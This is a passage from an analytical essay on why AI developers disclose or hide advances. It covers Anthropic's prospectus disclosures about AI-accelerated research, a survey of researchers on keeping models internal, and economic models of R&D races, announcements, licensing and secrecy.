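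The law is stricter about a prospectus, the document in which a company offers its shares. The rules require the company to describe its main risks, and buyers can sue if it leaves out a required material fact. Exaggeration is also riskier in a prospectus for an initial offering, because a 1995 law that protects companies' forecasts does not cover those offerings. The State of AI notes that Anthropic had talked about existential risk for years at little risk to itself, but did so in the prospectus under legal liability. That liability does little to discourage gloomy predictions, however, because investors seldom sue a company for warning them too much.

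Investors can also sue a company for describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let such a case proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned of possible privacy failures without mentioning one it had already found. This may explain why Anthropic revised its prospectus. In the first public version, on October 26, the company wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

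Zinner describes a warning in the same amendment that Anthropic might "imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The company meets this threshold when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. On November 10 Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

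Anthropic had been less forthcoming in August, before it had a public prospectus. Its public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

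The legal duties around the offering probably led Anthropic to publish the November statement sooner than it otherwise would have. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Elsewhere in the prospectus, it wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, and that it expects future ones to have abilities that could help people develop dangerous weapons, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A rival could learn that Anthropic expected to speed up, but not what unreleased models it already had.

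Since the listing, Anthropic has found it harder to give investors and rivals different information. If a listed company tells a large investor something material, it must tell the public too, unless the investor agrees to keep it confidential. Staff who know of a material secret can't lawfully sell their shares, except through sales they arranged before learning of it. A company whose employees own a lot of stock therefore has some reason to publish its advances, so that those employees can sell.

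Ordinary shareholders could do little to force a hidden model onto the market. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' holding company controls 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose.

### What researchers expected companies to do

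In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two came from nonprofits.

Twenty of the researchers gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. Across all 25 interviews, 17 researchers made the looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The table shows how many interviews contained each argument.

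| For keeping such models internal | Interviews | For releasing them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling them would help competitors | 12 | Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Computing power is scarce | 10 | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Others might copy or misuse them | 6 | Some companies' business or culture favours openness | 6 |
| | | Customers have expertise the company lacks | 4 |
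| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

The study is more useful for identifying reasons than for estimating how common they are. Only 14% of the people invited took part, and the researchers found many of them through personal contacts or papers on self-improving AI, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously. One researcher devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers about release into them.

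Some participants had predicted that companies would sell restricted versions of their models and keep the full ones, and Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came close to that. Others expected governments to stop companies from keeping powerful models to themselves. That prediction has held up less well so far, since the White House was delaying releases in mid-2026.

### Safety reasons and commercial ones

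Companies can have good safety reasons for withholding models or research. Criminals could have used Mythos Preview to find software flaws and exploit them before defenders had patched them. Publishing a method for defeating a model's safeguards is dangerous while people are still using that model. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that some safety research also shows how to make models more capable, so publishing it could speed up AI development. It would also help the company's competitors, so the company has both a safety reason and a competitive reason to keep the research secret.

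The essay lists several ways a company might profit from hoarding safety research. For example, it could advertise itself as the only safe developer, or be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. But safety research may often go unpublished because researchers are busy and writing up results takes time. The essay's author thinks such innocent reasons account for most unpublished safety work.

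A safety reason is easier to believe when acting on it costs the company money. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. Such a delay gives rivals time to win customers. What a company withholds can also indicate its motive. Anthropic limited only some of Fable 5's abilities, which fits a safety motive better than a wish to prevent distillation, since that wish would have been a reason to restrict all of them.

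Neither test works well for models that a company uses only internally. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a system that appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, and said it had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell. Yet its staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding and for generating data. Anthropic may have thought the improvement too small to justify a launch, since it was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It may have wanted the computing power for research, or preferred not to share a useful research tool with competitors. Any of these reasons would have led to the same public statements. Outsiders would need to see the internal discussions to tell them apart, and even those might show that managers agreed on the decision for different reasons.

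## When does announcing a breakthrough discourage a rival?

Announcing an advance may make rivals hurry to catch up, which has been the main danger discussed so far, but it may also make them slow down. A developer that learns it has fallen behind may decide that the contest is no longer worth so much money and staff. This drop in effort is the *discouragement effect*, and a developer that expects it has a reason to publicise its advances. Kocourek built his model of a patent race to find out when that reason is strong enough to justify an announcement.

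### A race of two breakthroughs

In this model, two firms compete for a patent. Each needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, and the first firm to make both takes the whole prize. At every moment, each firm chooses its effort, which is the rate at which its breakthroughs arrive. At an effort of 0.36, a firm waits an average of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, periods for a breakthrough. Cost rises with the square of effort, so doubling the rate quadruples the spending. Firms learn nothing from failed attempts, so a firm that has searched for a year is no closer to its next breakthrough than one that has just started.

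Suppose first that each firm can see how many breakthroughs the other has made. Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the value of the race to a firm with *a* breakthroughs whose rival has *b*, and let *e*(*a*, *b*) be that firm's effort. With a cost of ½*ke*² per period and a discount rate *r*, two equations describe the race:

*e*(*a*, *b*) = [*V*(*a*+1, *b*) − *V*(*a*, *b*)] / *k*

½*k* *e*(*a*, *b*)² = *e*(*b*, *a*) × [*V*(*a*, *b*) − *V*(*a*, *b*+1)] + *r* *V*(*a*, *b*)

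In the first equation, a firm's effort is proportional to what it would gain from its next breakthrough. In the second, the left side is the firm's net benefit from its own research. The right side is what it expects to lose from its rival's breakthrough, plus what it loses by waiting. A firm with two breakthroughs wins the prize, and its rival gets nothing.

This example uses a prize of 1, a cost parameter *k* of 1 and no discounting. When both firms have made one breakthrough, winning would raise a firm's value from *V* to 1, so its effort *e* is 1 − *V*. The second equation reduces to *e* = 2*V*. Solving the two gives *V* = 1/3 and *e* = 2/3. Working backwards from there gives the values and efforts for the rest of the race.

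| Position | Value of the race to the firm | Firm's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has a breakthrough | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| One ahead | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| One behind | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Both have one breakthrough | 0.33 | 0.67 |

When its rival makes the first breakthrough, a firm cuts its effort by 30%, from 0.36 to 0.25. A breakthrough would now only draw it level, rather than put it in the lead as it would have at the start, and the intense contest that follows is worth 0.33 to it. The leader hardly speeds up, because it will probably win anyway. If the laggard catches up, both firms work much harder, because whichever makes the next breakthrough wins everything.

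So news of a lead slows a rival that is behind but speeds up one that is level. The rival that is behind can slow down even when it has a chance of winning, as in the example, where it wins about one race in five.

Ding assumes nearly the reverse, that a rival gains more from hurrying when the other lab has made an advance the rival can still contest. The two models differ on how much catching up is worth. In Ding's, the rival might still save its market by acting early. In Kocourek's, the laggard has already missed its best opportunity, which was to get ahead first, and anything it does next is worth less. Which assumption fits AI probably depends on the advance. A rival could easily hurry to defend its market against a new coding product, but respond to a long lead in basic research by putting its money elsewhere.

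### When each firm has to guess

Real firms rarely see each other's progress so clearly. In the private version of the race, a firm knows only its own position and the fact that nobody has yet won. It starts out certain that its rival has no breakthrough. If *p* is the probability it later assigns to the rival having made one, then *p* changes at the rate

(1 − *p*) × (*e*₀ − *p* *e*₁)

where *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the rival's efforts before and after its first breakthrough. The longer the race goes on without a winner, the closer *p* comes to a level short of certainty, which is about 58% with the numbers of the example.

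A firm's effort changes with this belief. A firm without a breakthrough grows more pessimistic about its chances and gradually cuts its effort towards 0.31. Once it makes a breakthrough, its effort jumps, then keeps rising towards 0.54 as it comes to suspect that its rival is level with it. The discouragement effect therefore operates to some extent even when neither firm announces anything, because a firm that is making no progress assumes its rival may be doing better.

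An announcement discourages a rival only to the extent that it proves the leader is further ahead than the rival already feared, which weakens the case for announcing. The difference between the feared lead and the proven lead is large early in the race and much smaller later.

### Who announces

Kocourek then lets a firm prove its first breakthrough whenever it likes, without revealing how it made it. Announcing the breakthrough discourages a rival that has none, but it also has two drawbacks for the firm. A rival that already has a breakthrough, or makes one later, will know that the firms are level and work harder. The firm also can no longer hide its breakthrough from the rival, while the rival can still hide one from the firm.

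The second cost is larger than it looks, because a firm never announces a breakthrough after its rival has. Suppose A has announced and B then makes its own breakthrough. Only B knows for certain that they are level. Telling A would only make A speed up, so B says nothing, works harder than A and has better prospects. Announcing first therefore leaves A knowing less than B for the rest of the race.

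Whether the discouragement is worth these costs depends on how hard the research is. Kocourek measures difficulty by multiplying the cost parameter by the discount rate and dividing by the prize, so research counts as hard if it is expensive, slow to pay off for an impatient firm, or worth little. His numerical results fall into three ranges:

- Below about 0.11, firms never announce.
- Above about 0.17, a firm announces its breakthrough at once, unless its rival has already announced.
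- In between, each firm would like somebody to announce but would prefer it to be the other one. Each announces with some probability until a certain date, and after that neither ever does.

He also gives these thresholds in terms of profit, which is easier to interpret. A firm with no rival, still two breakthroughs from the patent, could expect to net some share of the prize after paying for its research and allowing for the wait. If that share is more than about 35%, two firms like it would stay silent when racing each other. If it is less than about 26%, they would announce at once.

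In the worked example, which has no discounting and therefore zero difficulty, nobody announces, even though news of a lead cuts a laggard's effort by 30%. Repeating the calculation for public progress with a discount rate of 0.2, which is in the range where firms announce, helps to show why. The laggard's effort falls by about the same proportion, from 0.34 to 0.24. But when the laggard draws level, the leader's effort rises by only 36%, from 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 76% in the original example. The leader is also more likely to finish before the laggard catches up, with a probability of 69% instead of 60%. Harder research therefore does little to strengthen the discouragement, but it makes a race between equals less likely and reduces the jump in the leader's effort when one happens.

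The result also changes when the firms are unequal. In one of Kocourek's cases, research costs one firm twice as much as it costs the other. The lower-cost firm announces immediately if it succeeds before a certain date, while the higher-cost firm never announces. A firm is also more willing to announce if others already suspect it has a head start. In both cases, the announcing firm has more reason to think its rival is behind and will stay behind.

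Kocourek found that firms always earn more when they can choose whether to announce a breakthrough than when rivals automatically see it, and at least as much as when nobody can prove one. The differences are tiny, around half a percent of a firm's expected payoff, and the comparison leaves out effects on customers and the public. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) studies a different kind of race, in which firms with separate evidence about a risky project compete to invest first. It also finds that policies promoting disclosure by everyone may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

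Many of Kocourek's 2021 results about announcing rest on numerical solutions, not general proofs. He notes that the model also leaves out several effects a real firm would consider: an announcement may attract investment, leak technology, or show rivals that a problem has a solution. He and Kováč wrote a 2026 version of the paper, which Ding describes as an analysis of when news of progress discourages a rival from continuing.

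### When the news helps the rival

The knowledge an announcement gives away can lead a developer to hide its most important advances, which it would otherwise announce to discourage a rival. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, studied a leader that has finished the first stage of a project and a follower that has not. The follower knows this, but not how good the leader's result is or whether the leader will pay for the second stage or drop the project. Disclosure costs the leader a little, and a leader about to drop the project gains nothing from it, so the follower can take disclosure as a sign that the leader will continue. That may persuade the follower to quit, but disclosure also gives it part of the leader's knowledge.

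His formulas show how the two effects interact. Suppose the quality of each firm's first-stage result is rated from 0 to 1, the second stage costs 0.5, and competition reduces each firm's revenue by 20% if both continue. A follower that expects the leader to continue then needs a result of at least 0.25 to make the second stage worthwhile. At this cost, a follower that expects the leader to quit would always continue. Now suppose that disclosure closes half the gap between a weaker follower's result and the leader's.

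If the leader discloses a result of 0.3, a follower with 0.1 moves up to 0.2, which is still too low, so it quits. If the leader discloses 0.9 instead, the same follower moves up to 0.5 and stays in. Even a follower with nothing would reach 0.45. A leader with a very good result therefore can't discourage followers by revealing it, because the disclosure helps every follower enough to keep it in the race.

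When competition is weak and the second stage is moderately expensive, Gill finds that leaders with poor results give up and say nothing, while those with promising results disclose them. Leaders with very good results keep them secret unless disclosure gives away very little. The more disclosure gives away, the wider the range of results leaders keep secret.

His other cases depend on what the follower would have done anyway. If the second stage is cheap and competition is not too strong, nothing will drive the follower out, so the leader keeps quiet. If the second stage is expensive, there is an equilibrium in which the leader discloses whenever it continues, because disclosure always deters the follower. With strong competition and moderate costs, the leader continues however poor its result, and the follower knows this. Disclosure then can't make the leader look more committed than silence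 does, and could only help the follower.

Firms in some industries announce unfinished work. Gill cites figures from Bayus and colleagues on 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60% launched at least six months after they were announced, and 22% at least a year after. Experts saw Netscape's early announcement of electronic publishing software as an attempt to keep Microsoft out of that market. Microsoft's own competitors complained that it sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. Gill suggests Boeing's early publicity for the aircraft it called the 7E7, announced in 2002 for service in 2008, as another example. Boeing said in a press release that naming the aircraft "signals the company's commitment".

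These examples show that firms announce early and that people in the industry sometimes suspected them of trying to deter rivals. They are weak evidence that deterrence worked. A software company has other reasons to announce a product a year ahead, such as persuading customers to wait instead of buying a competitor's. The complaint about Microsoft also concerns announcing progress that a firm hasn't made, which the models of Kocourek and Gill both rule out.

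Even an announcement with no technical content can help a rival by showing that a problem has a solution. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, modelled two firms that don't know whether the first stage of their project is possible. A firm that discloses a solution collects a reward for the first stage, but the other firm can then start on the second stage too. In the model, firms disclose early successes but hide later ones, and a firm that still has no solution after long enough quits. An earlier paper, *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), reached the same conclusion about early and late successes.

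A firm hides a late success because its rival is close to giving up. Suppose both firms initially put the chance that the first stage is possible at 50%, and that if it is, each would need two years on average to solve it. While each expects the other to disclose any success, a year without news from either lowers that estimate to 27%. Before long the rival will conclude that the problem can't be solved and quit. In this model silence discourages the rival, and an announcement would bring it back into the race.

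The same doubt would undo the discouragement effect in Kocourek's example. A firm's effort there depends on its gain from a breakthrough, which is at most 0.62 at the start. If the firm thinks there is only a 27% chance that any effort can succeed, its effort will be no more than about 0.17. When a rival's announcement proves that the breakthrough is possible, a firm that was about to quit learns that it is behind but also that the problem can be solved, and it raises its effort to 0.25.

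Ding describes a 2026 working paper by Shao, Wu and Zhang in which a milestone shows a rival both that the project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. Firms in the paper disclose a milestone when evidence of the lead influences the rival more than evidence of feasibility. The strength of each influence varies. Proof of feasibility matters most when people in the field had thought the result unlikely, and hardly at all when everybody expected it within the year.

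The effect of an announcement also depends on how similar the firms' research is. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, modelled a leader that announces a pending patent without explaining the technology. A follower on a different technical path learns little about its own chances, and the prospect of infringing the patent may deter it. A follower on a similar path learns that its own project is more likely to succeed, so it may invest when it otherwise would not have. Using press releases from American firms, Angenendt and Ganglmair found more such announcements in industries where firms' research appeared to have less in common, judging by how similar their products were. This suggests that firms make roughly the calculation in the model, but it doesn't show that rivals were deterred, because the data covered leaders' announcements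 and not followers' responses.

### How well the race describes AI

AI developers differ from Kocourek's two firms in several ways, and most of the differences make an announcement less attractive.

The model has two firms, but there are more than two AI developers. A firm in the model gains by announcing only if it expects its rival to be behind and to stay behind. If any given rival has a 20% chance of having made the same breakthrough, a developer with one rival has an 80% chance of being alone in front. With four rivals, and independent chances, it has only a 41% chance. In the worked example, a rival that learns it is level raises its effort by 0.29, while one that learns it is behind lowers its effort by 0.11. As a rough guide, it would take nearly three rivals slowing down to offset one speeding up. The effort of a rival that is behind also matters less to the leader, because that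 rival needs two breakthroughs to win. These figures are only suggestive, since a model with several firms could give different efforts.

AI development also has no patent that ends the race. A developer that comes second with a strong model can still sell it, and can overtake the leader with the next one. Kocourek cites work by Hörner on races that never end, where the firm in front earns profits for as long as it stays there. In those races, competition isn't necessarily fiercest when the firms are closest. This undermines both the claim that laggards slow down and the claim that level rivals speed up, though it doesn't establish the opposite. Gill's model has no finishing line either, since both firms can bring a product to market, yet the leader can still drive the follower out. But this result depends on Gill's assumption that the follower can quit for good. A large AI company that hears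 of a rival's advance is more likely to move staff and computing power between projects than to quit.

Recent models of AI competition also have no final prize. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a developer's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rivals', while progress at the frontier raises the risk of a disaster that would harm everyone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms have slowed down for safety, but one secretly returns to full speed. By the time the other notices and speeds up, the first has a lasting lead. If both had been moving at half speed and the deception took six months to notice, the lead would equal three months of full-speed work. The first firm benefits from hiding because an announcement would lead its rival to speed up sooner.

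In Gill's model, an announcement discourages a rival by showing that the leader is committed to continuing. The leading AI developers hardly doubt each other's commitment, and they already expect companies like OpenAI and Google to keep training models. Their situation resembles Gill's case of strong competition, in which the follower already assumes that the leader will continue and the leader discloses nothing. An announcement might have more effect on a company that is still deciding whether to enter, or on a leading developer's choice of which problem to work on.

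AI developers build similar systems with similar methods, so a rival that sees one system solve a famous problem can infer that its own system, or its next one, might solve it too. According to Ding, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Rumours carry no technical details, so if these helped OpenAI, it was by suggesting that the problem was within reach.

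The remaining factor is the difficulty of the research, and AI could fall on either side of Kocourek's thresholds. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, which favours announcing, but the prize is enormous and developers expect to reach it soon, which favours silence. His comparison with a firm that has no rivals implies that a company would have no reason to announce an intermediate breakthrough to discourage others if it believed that, without competition, it could keep more than a third of the value of advanced AI after all its costs. The leading developers' investors seem at least that optimistic.

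The wish to attract investors, customers and recruits explains most AI company announcements better than the wish to discourage rivals, and a company may publish for those reasons even though it expects some rivals to speed up. An announcement is most likely to discourage rivals when the developer is far ahead, others need a long time to catch up, and everyone already knew that the advance was possible. A company with a large advantage in computing power might meet all three conditions if it announced how much its next model had improved from its larger size alone. Announcing a surprising new training method would be unlikely to discourage rivals, because they would learn that such a method exists and have a reason to look for it.

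## Why would a firm hide a tool that speeds up its research?

In Kocourek's race, a breakthrough is a step towards the prize, but many breakthroughs are also tools. A better method of making vaccines, or an AI system that writes code, helps its owner finish sooner and would do the same for a rival. Kim and Poggi (2025) find in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* that a firm may hide such a tool even when it could patent the tool and its rival would pay well to license it.

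### A slow way and a fast way

Two firms race to finish a product. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and each pays a running cost until then. A firm can start building at once with an old technology, or search for a new one that would let it build faster. It can also split its effort between the two.

For example, suppose a firm using the old technology finishes the product at a rate of 0.2 per period, or in five periods on average, and a firm using the new one finishes at a rate of 1, or in one period on average. A firm that searches for the new technology finds it at a rate of 0.4, or in two and a half periods on average. Searching and then building therefore takes three and a half periods on average, which is less than five, so both firms begin by searching. Each firm pays a running cost of 1 per period, and the prize is 10.

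If firm A finds the tool and firm B learns of it, B's best response is to stop searching and build at once with the old technology, even though that is normally slower. Kim and Poggi call this the *fall-back* strategy. A will probably finish soon, so B needs a method that could succeed immediately. With the old technology, B wins one race in six. If it kept searching, it would win only one in seven, because it would have to find the tool before A finished and then win an even race.

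B's response depends on how hard the tool is to find. With the other numbers unchanged, B falls back if a search takes between 2 and 3.3 periods on average. If the tool is easier to find, B keeps searching regardless of what it hears about A. If it is harder, neither firm would have started searching. The discouragement effect reduces B's spending, whereas falling back only changes what B spends it on.

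If A says nothing, B doesn't know when to switch to the old technology. As in Kocourek's race, B's suspicion grows but then levels off. B puts the chance that A has the tool at 23% after one period and 36% after three, and never goes above 40%. It would need to be 60% sure before switching, so it keeps looking for the tool even after A has found it.

### License it or hide it

The table shows what each firm can expect to earn from the moment A finds the tool, after running costs.

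| What happens | A, prize of 10 | B, prize of 10 | A, prize of 40 | B, prize of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patents the tool and licenses it to B | 8.2 | 0.8 | 33.2 | 5.8 |
| A hides the tool and B keeps searching | 7.7 | 0.6 | 33.4 | 4.9 |
| B knows that A has the tool but can't use it | 7.5 | 0.8 | 32.5 | 5.8 |
| The tool spreads to B free of charge | 4.5 | 4.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

With a prize of 10, A does best by licensing the tool to B. It charges the highest fee B would accept, about 3.7, and the two then race as equals. With a prize of 40, A does slightly better by hiding the tool.

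A licenses the tool when the prize is below 29 and hides it when the prize is above 29. The two firms' earnings always add up to the prize minus their running costs. Licensing shortens the rest of the race from an average of 0.86 periods to 0.5, which saves the firms 0.71 between them, whatever the prize. But B has to learn of the tool before it can license it, and an informed B can refuse the offer and fall back, which gives it a one-in-six chance of winning instead of one in seven. A has to reduce its fee to match, and the reduction grows with the prize. After that reduction, A gains (29 − prize)/42 by licensing instead of hiding.

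This simplified case assumes that A knows B hasn't found the tool, and that B could use the tool freely if B found it later. Relaxing the first assumption changes little. A would never put the chance that B already has the tool above 40%. Even at 40%, with a prize of 40, hiding is worth 27.9 to A and patenting is worth 27.7.

The second assumption matters much more. If a firm hides a tool, its rival may find the same tool, patent it and demand a fee. Some countries' laws give the first firm a *prior-use defence*, a right to keep using what it developed independently. Kim and Poggi show that both firms hide their discoveries only if the prize is large and this defence is strong. In the example, the defence must succeed at least 89% of the time. If it succeeds 95% of the time, firms license when the prize is below about 36 and hide when it is above about 55. In between, Kim and Poggi expect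 firms to patent some of the time. If the prize is 40, the first firm has no protection, and the rival would patent the tool if it found it, then hiding is worth 29.5 to A, compared with 33.2 from licensing.

If prior users are well protected, a bigger prize can therefore slow innovation. When the prize is too small, nobody enters the race. A moderate prize leads firms to search and share what they find, and a very large one leads them to search and hide what they find. In the example, the whole race takes 2.1 periods on average if the firms hide their discoveries and 1.75 if they share them. Almost all of the difference comes from only one firm having the tool, and very little from the other firm searching when it should have fallen back.

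The finding about large prizes is more fragile than the one about prior users. A's payoffs from licensing and hiding differ by less than half a unit in either column of the table, so small changes to the model can reverse the choice. Kim and Poggi stress that firms hide even when the patent holder has all the bargaining power. If the firms instead split the gain from a licence equally, A would start hiding at a prize of 15 rather than 29. Impatience makes hiding less attractive. The firms in the model don't mind waiting for the prize, so finishing early only saves them running costs. If they discount the future by 10% a period, finishing early is worth more when the prize is larger, and A prefers to license at any prize. With a prize of 40, it earns 31.8 by licensing and 31.0 by hiding.

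### Without patents or fees

Patents are a poor way to protect AI training methods. A patent publishes the method, and rivals train their models in private, so the patent holder would struggle to detect who was using it. *Protecting Intermediate Innovations When Ideas Are Scarce* (2026) points out that patenting an intermediate innovation can also invite competition to develop the final product. The developer could try to sell the method as a trade secret, but a buyer would want to know the method before paying, and might then have no need to pay.

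If A can't collect a fee, the first row of the table no longer applies, and with a prize of 10, A must choose between 7.7 from hiding the tool and 4.5 from giving it away. Sharing would raise the two firms' combined earnings from 8.3 to 9.0, but A would lose 3.2 and B would gain more than that. A would need some outside reward worth about a third of the prize, such as reputation or new recruits, to make sharing worthwhile. Kim and Poggi cite a 2023 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues in which competitors can copy an intermediate discovery once a firm discloses it. In that paper too, a large final reward can lead firms to withhold the discovery.

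Announcing the tool without explaining it lowers A's earnings far less, from 7.7 to 7.5, or by about 2% of the prize. A modest benefit from investors or customers would justify that loss. Anthropic made this choice with Model 2. A could lose more by announcing a surprising tool, because the announcement would also reveal that such a tool is possible. In Kim and Poggi's race, B knows from the start that the new technology can be found, so it learns only that A has succeeded.

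The case for sharing is stronger when the tool is a trained model instead of a method. A developer can rent out a model without revealing how it was made, and can cut off a customer that stops paying. This is the closest AI equivalent of Kim and Poggi's licence, although a customer might copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. Two developers with different methods could also swap them, which would avoid having to set a price. But each would have to trust the other to hand over something of similar value, and each would give up some of the advantage its own method gave it over the other.

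### When the tool helps find the next one

Kim and Poggi model a tool that helps a firm build one product faster. They leave races with longer chains of breakthroughs to future work, and they don't discuss AI. An AI system that does AI research would also speed up the search for its own successor. Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems internal. The calculations below extend Kim and Poggi's model to this case and are not in their paper.

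Suppose A has found the first tool, and both firms want a second that a firm can find only after it has the first. A firm without the first tool searches for it at a rate of 0.4. If the first tool doesn't speed up the search for the second, A has a 75% chance of finding the second tool before B. That chance rises to 83% if the first tool doubles A's search rate and 87.5% if it triples it. If A had given the first tool to B, each firm would have had a 50% chance. The more the first tool speeds up research, the more A lowers its chance of finding the second tool first by giving the first one away.

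That doesn't necessarily make hiding better than selling. A tool that helps A more would also help B more, so B would pay more for it. Hiding becomes more attractive mainly when A can't collect what the tool is worth to B, and a developer would find it hard to price a system whose main product is discoveries nobody has made yet.

The fall-back response is less likely in AI development. In the original model, B abandons its search because the race is about to end and second place earns nothing. AI development has no such ending, and a company that stopped looking for better research tools would fall further behind. Even a modest reward for second place changes B's choice. If the prize were 10 and second place were worth 4, B would earn 1.36 by continuing to search and 1.25 by falling back until A finished. B would keep searching whether or not it knew about A's tool, so A would gain nothing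 by hiding the tool's existence. A would still want to keep the method secret so that B couldn't copy it. For AI research tools, preventing spillover is probably a better reason for secrecy than hoping a rival will waste its effort.

A purely internal tool may also be harder to keep secret from a suspicious rival. In the original race, B's suspicion stops rising at 40% because a firm with the tool would usually have finished its product. If A uses the tool only for research, and B wouldn't see the results, B can't infer anything from the lack of a product. After three periods, B should think it 70% likely that A has the tool, and B's suspicion keeps rising towards certainty. This assumes B has a good idea of how hard A is looking for the tool and how difficult it is to find, which rival AI developers know only roughly.

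### Hiding an advance to improve it

Firms also keep an advance secret because it isn't ready. *Researcher's Dilemma*, by Mariotti, Bobtcheff and Bolte, studies researchers who each have a breakthrough in private and decide how long to develop it before disclosing it. Waiting improves the work, but another researcher may publish first and take the credit.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, explain how the fear of being overtaken gradually ends this kind of secrecy. Two firms improve their innovations in secret. Improvements arrive at random, and either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. Each firm patents once its innovation is valuable enough, but the value it requires falls over time because its rival becomes more likely to file first. At the start, a firm knows that its rival has little to patent. Later, the rival has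 probably made some progress, and even a small improvement might lead it to file.

The minimum value a firm will accept before it patents can fall a long way during a race. Suppose each firm's innovation improves about once a period, by 1 on average, with many small improvements and a few large ones. Suppose also that research costs 0.2 a period, firms discount the future by 10% a period, and the firm that patents second gets nothing. Hopenhayn and Squintani's formulas then imply that a firm would at first wait for an innovation worth about 8, almost exactly what it would wait for if it had no rival. Late in the race it would settle for 0.73, because by then it expects the rival's next improvement to end the race.

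If the firms could see each other's progress, they would patent much sooner. In the same example, one of them would always have filed by the time their two innovations were worth about 1.45 in total. Each would know when the other was close to filing and would try to file first, so the other would plan to file even earlier. Secrecy slows disclosure because it leaves each firm unsure how close the other is to filing.

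This leads to some odd predictions about policy. Leaks and espionage should make firms disclose earlier. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that more industrial espionage may help explain why American patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s, though they accept that a legal change favouring patent holders may also have contributed. Stronger patents can delay disclosure, because they increase both the value of what a firm has now and the value of what it might have after further work. When research is expensive relative to the cost of developing the finished innovation, the second effect is larger and firms wait longer.

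Song and Zhao find nearly the opposite pattern, with firms disclosing early successes and hiding late ones. The period of hiding can be short. In their numerical example, firms start out 80% sure that the first stage of a project is possible, and if it is, each would solve it in one period on average. The first stage earns 1 and the second 0.2, and research on the first stage costs 0.8 a period. Firms disclose a success that comes before 0.10 periods, hide one that comes between 0.10 and 0.29, and quit at 0.29 if they haven't succeeded.

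If research costs only 0.2 a period, firms start hiding later, after 1.35 periods, and quit later, after 1.54, but the window for hiding is the same length. The window is longer when the second reward is larger relative to the first. Timing differs between the two models because firms wait for different reasons. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, firms wait for their own work to improve, while in Song and Zhao's, a successful firm waits for its rival to leave.

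Firms may refine an advance in secret even when they are partners. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2021) models several firms that share a technology and divide their time between using it and improving it. Sharing a small improvement makes the technology more profitable to use, so the other firms spend less time improving it. In one equilibrium, each firm therefore hides its improvements until they add up to something large, and all the firms stop improving the technology once one discloses. Hiding leads firms to duplicate each other's work and delays the benefits of the improvements. But if there are many partners and the size of improvements is uncertain enough, they can all be better off than if they had to disclose everything. This might apply to companies that build on the same open-source software, but it has little to do with AI developers racing each other.

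A firm that refines its work in secret also gives up the chance to learn from outsiders. Gans (2026), in *Competitive Exposure and Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, compares public and quiet tests of a new venture. Where public tests are better at exposing bad ideas, an entrepreneur who tests quietly is more likely to launch a bad venture, but may still choose secrecy to protect a lead. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Strategic Information Asceticism*, describe firms that avoid gathering useful information because it might leak. According to the paper, OpenAI released ChatGPT suddenly instead of testing it more extensively, to prevent competitors from responding. A developer that hides a model for the same reason may know less about the model's faults when it releases it.

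Fear of being overtaken leads a developer to disclose an advance only if there is a reward for disclosing first. With a mathematical proof, the reward is credit, which goes to whoever publishes first. There is usually no similar reward for disclosing an internal research tool. If a rival builds the same tool, the developer loses some of its lead but can keep using its own, and disclosing earlier would not have protected that lead. This may be why AI companies published mathematical results so readily in 2026 while keeping the models that produced them in-house.

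## What happened when firms in other industries chose secrecy?

Manufacturers have long sold products while hiding how they made them, much as an AI company does when it publishes a proof but withholds the model that produced it. Economists have surveyed manufacturers about this secrecy since the 1980s.

### How much firms rely on secrecy

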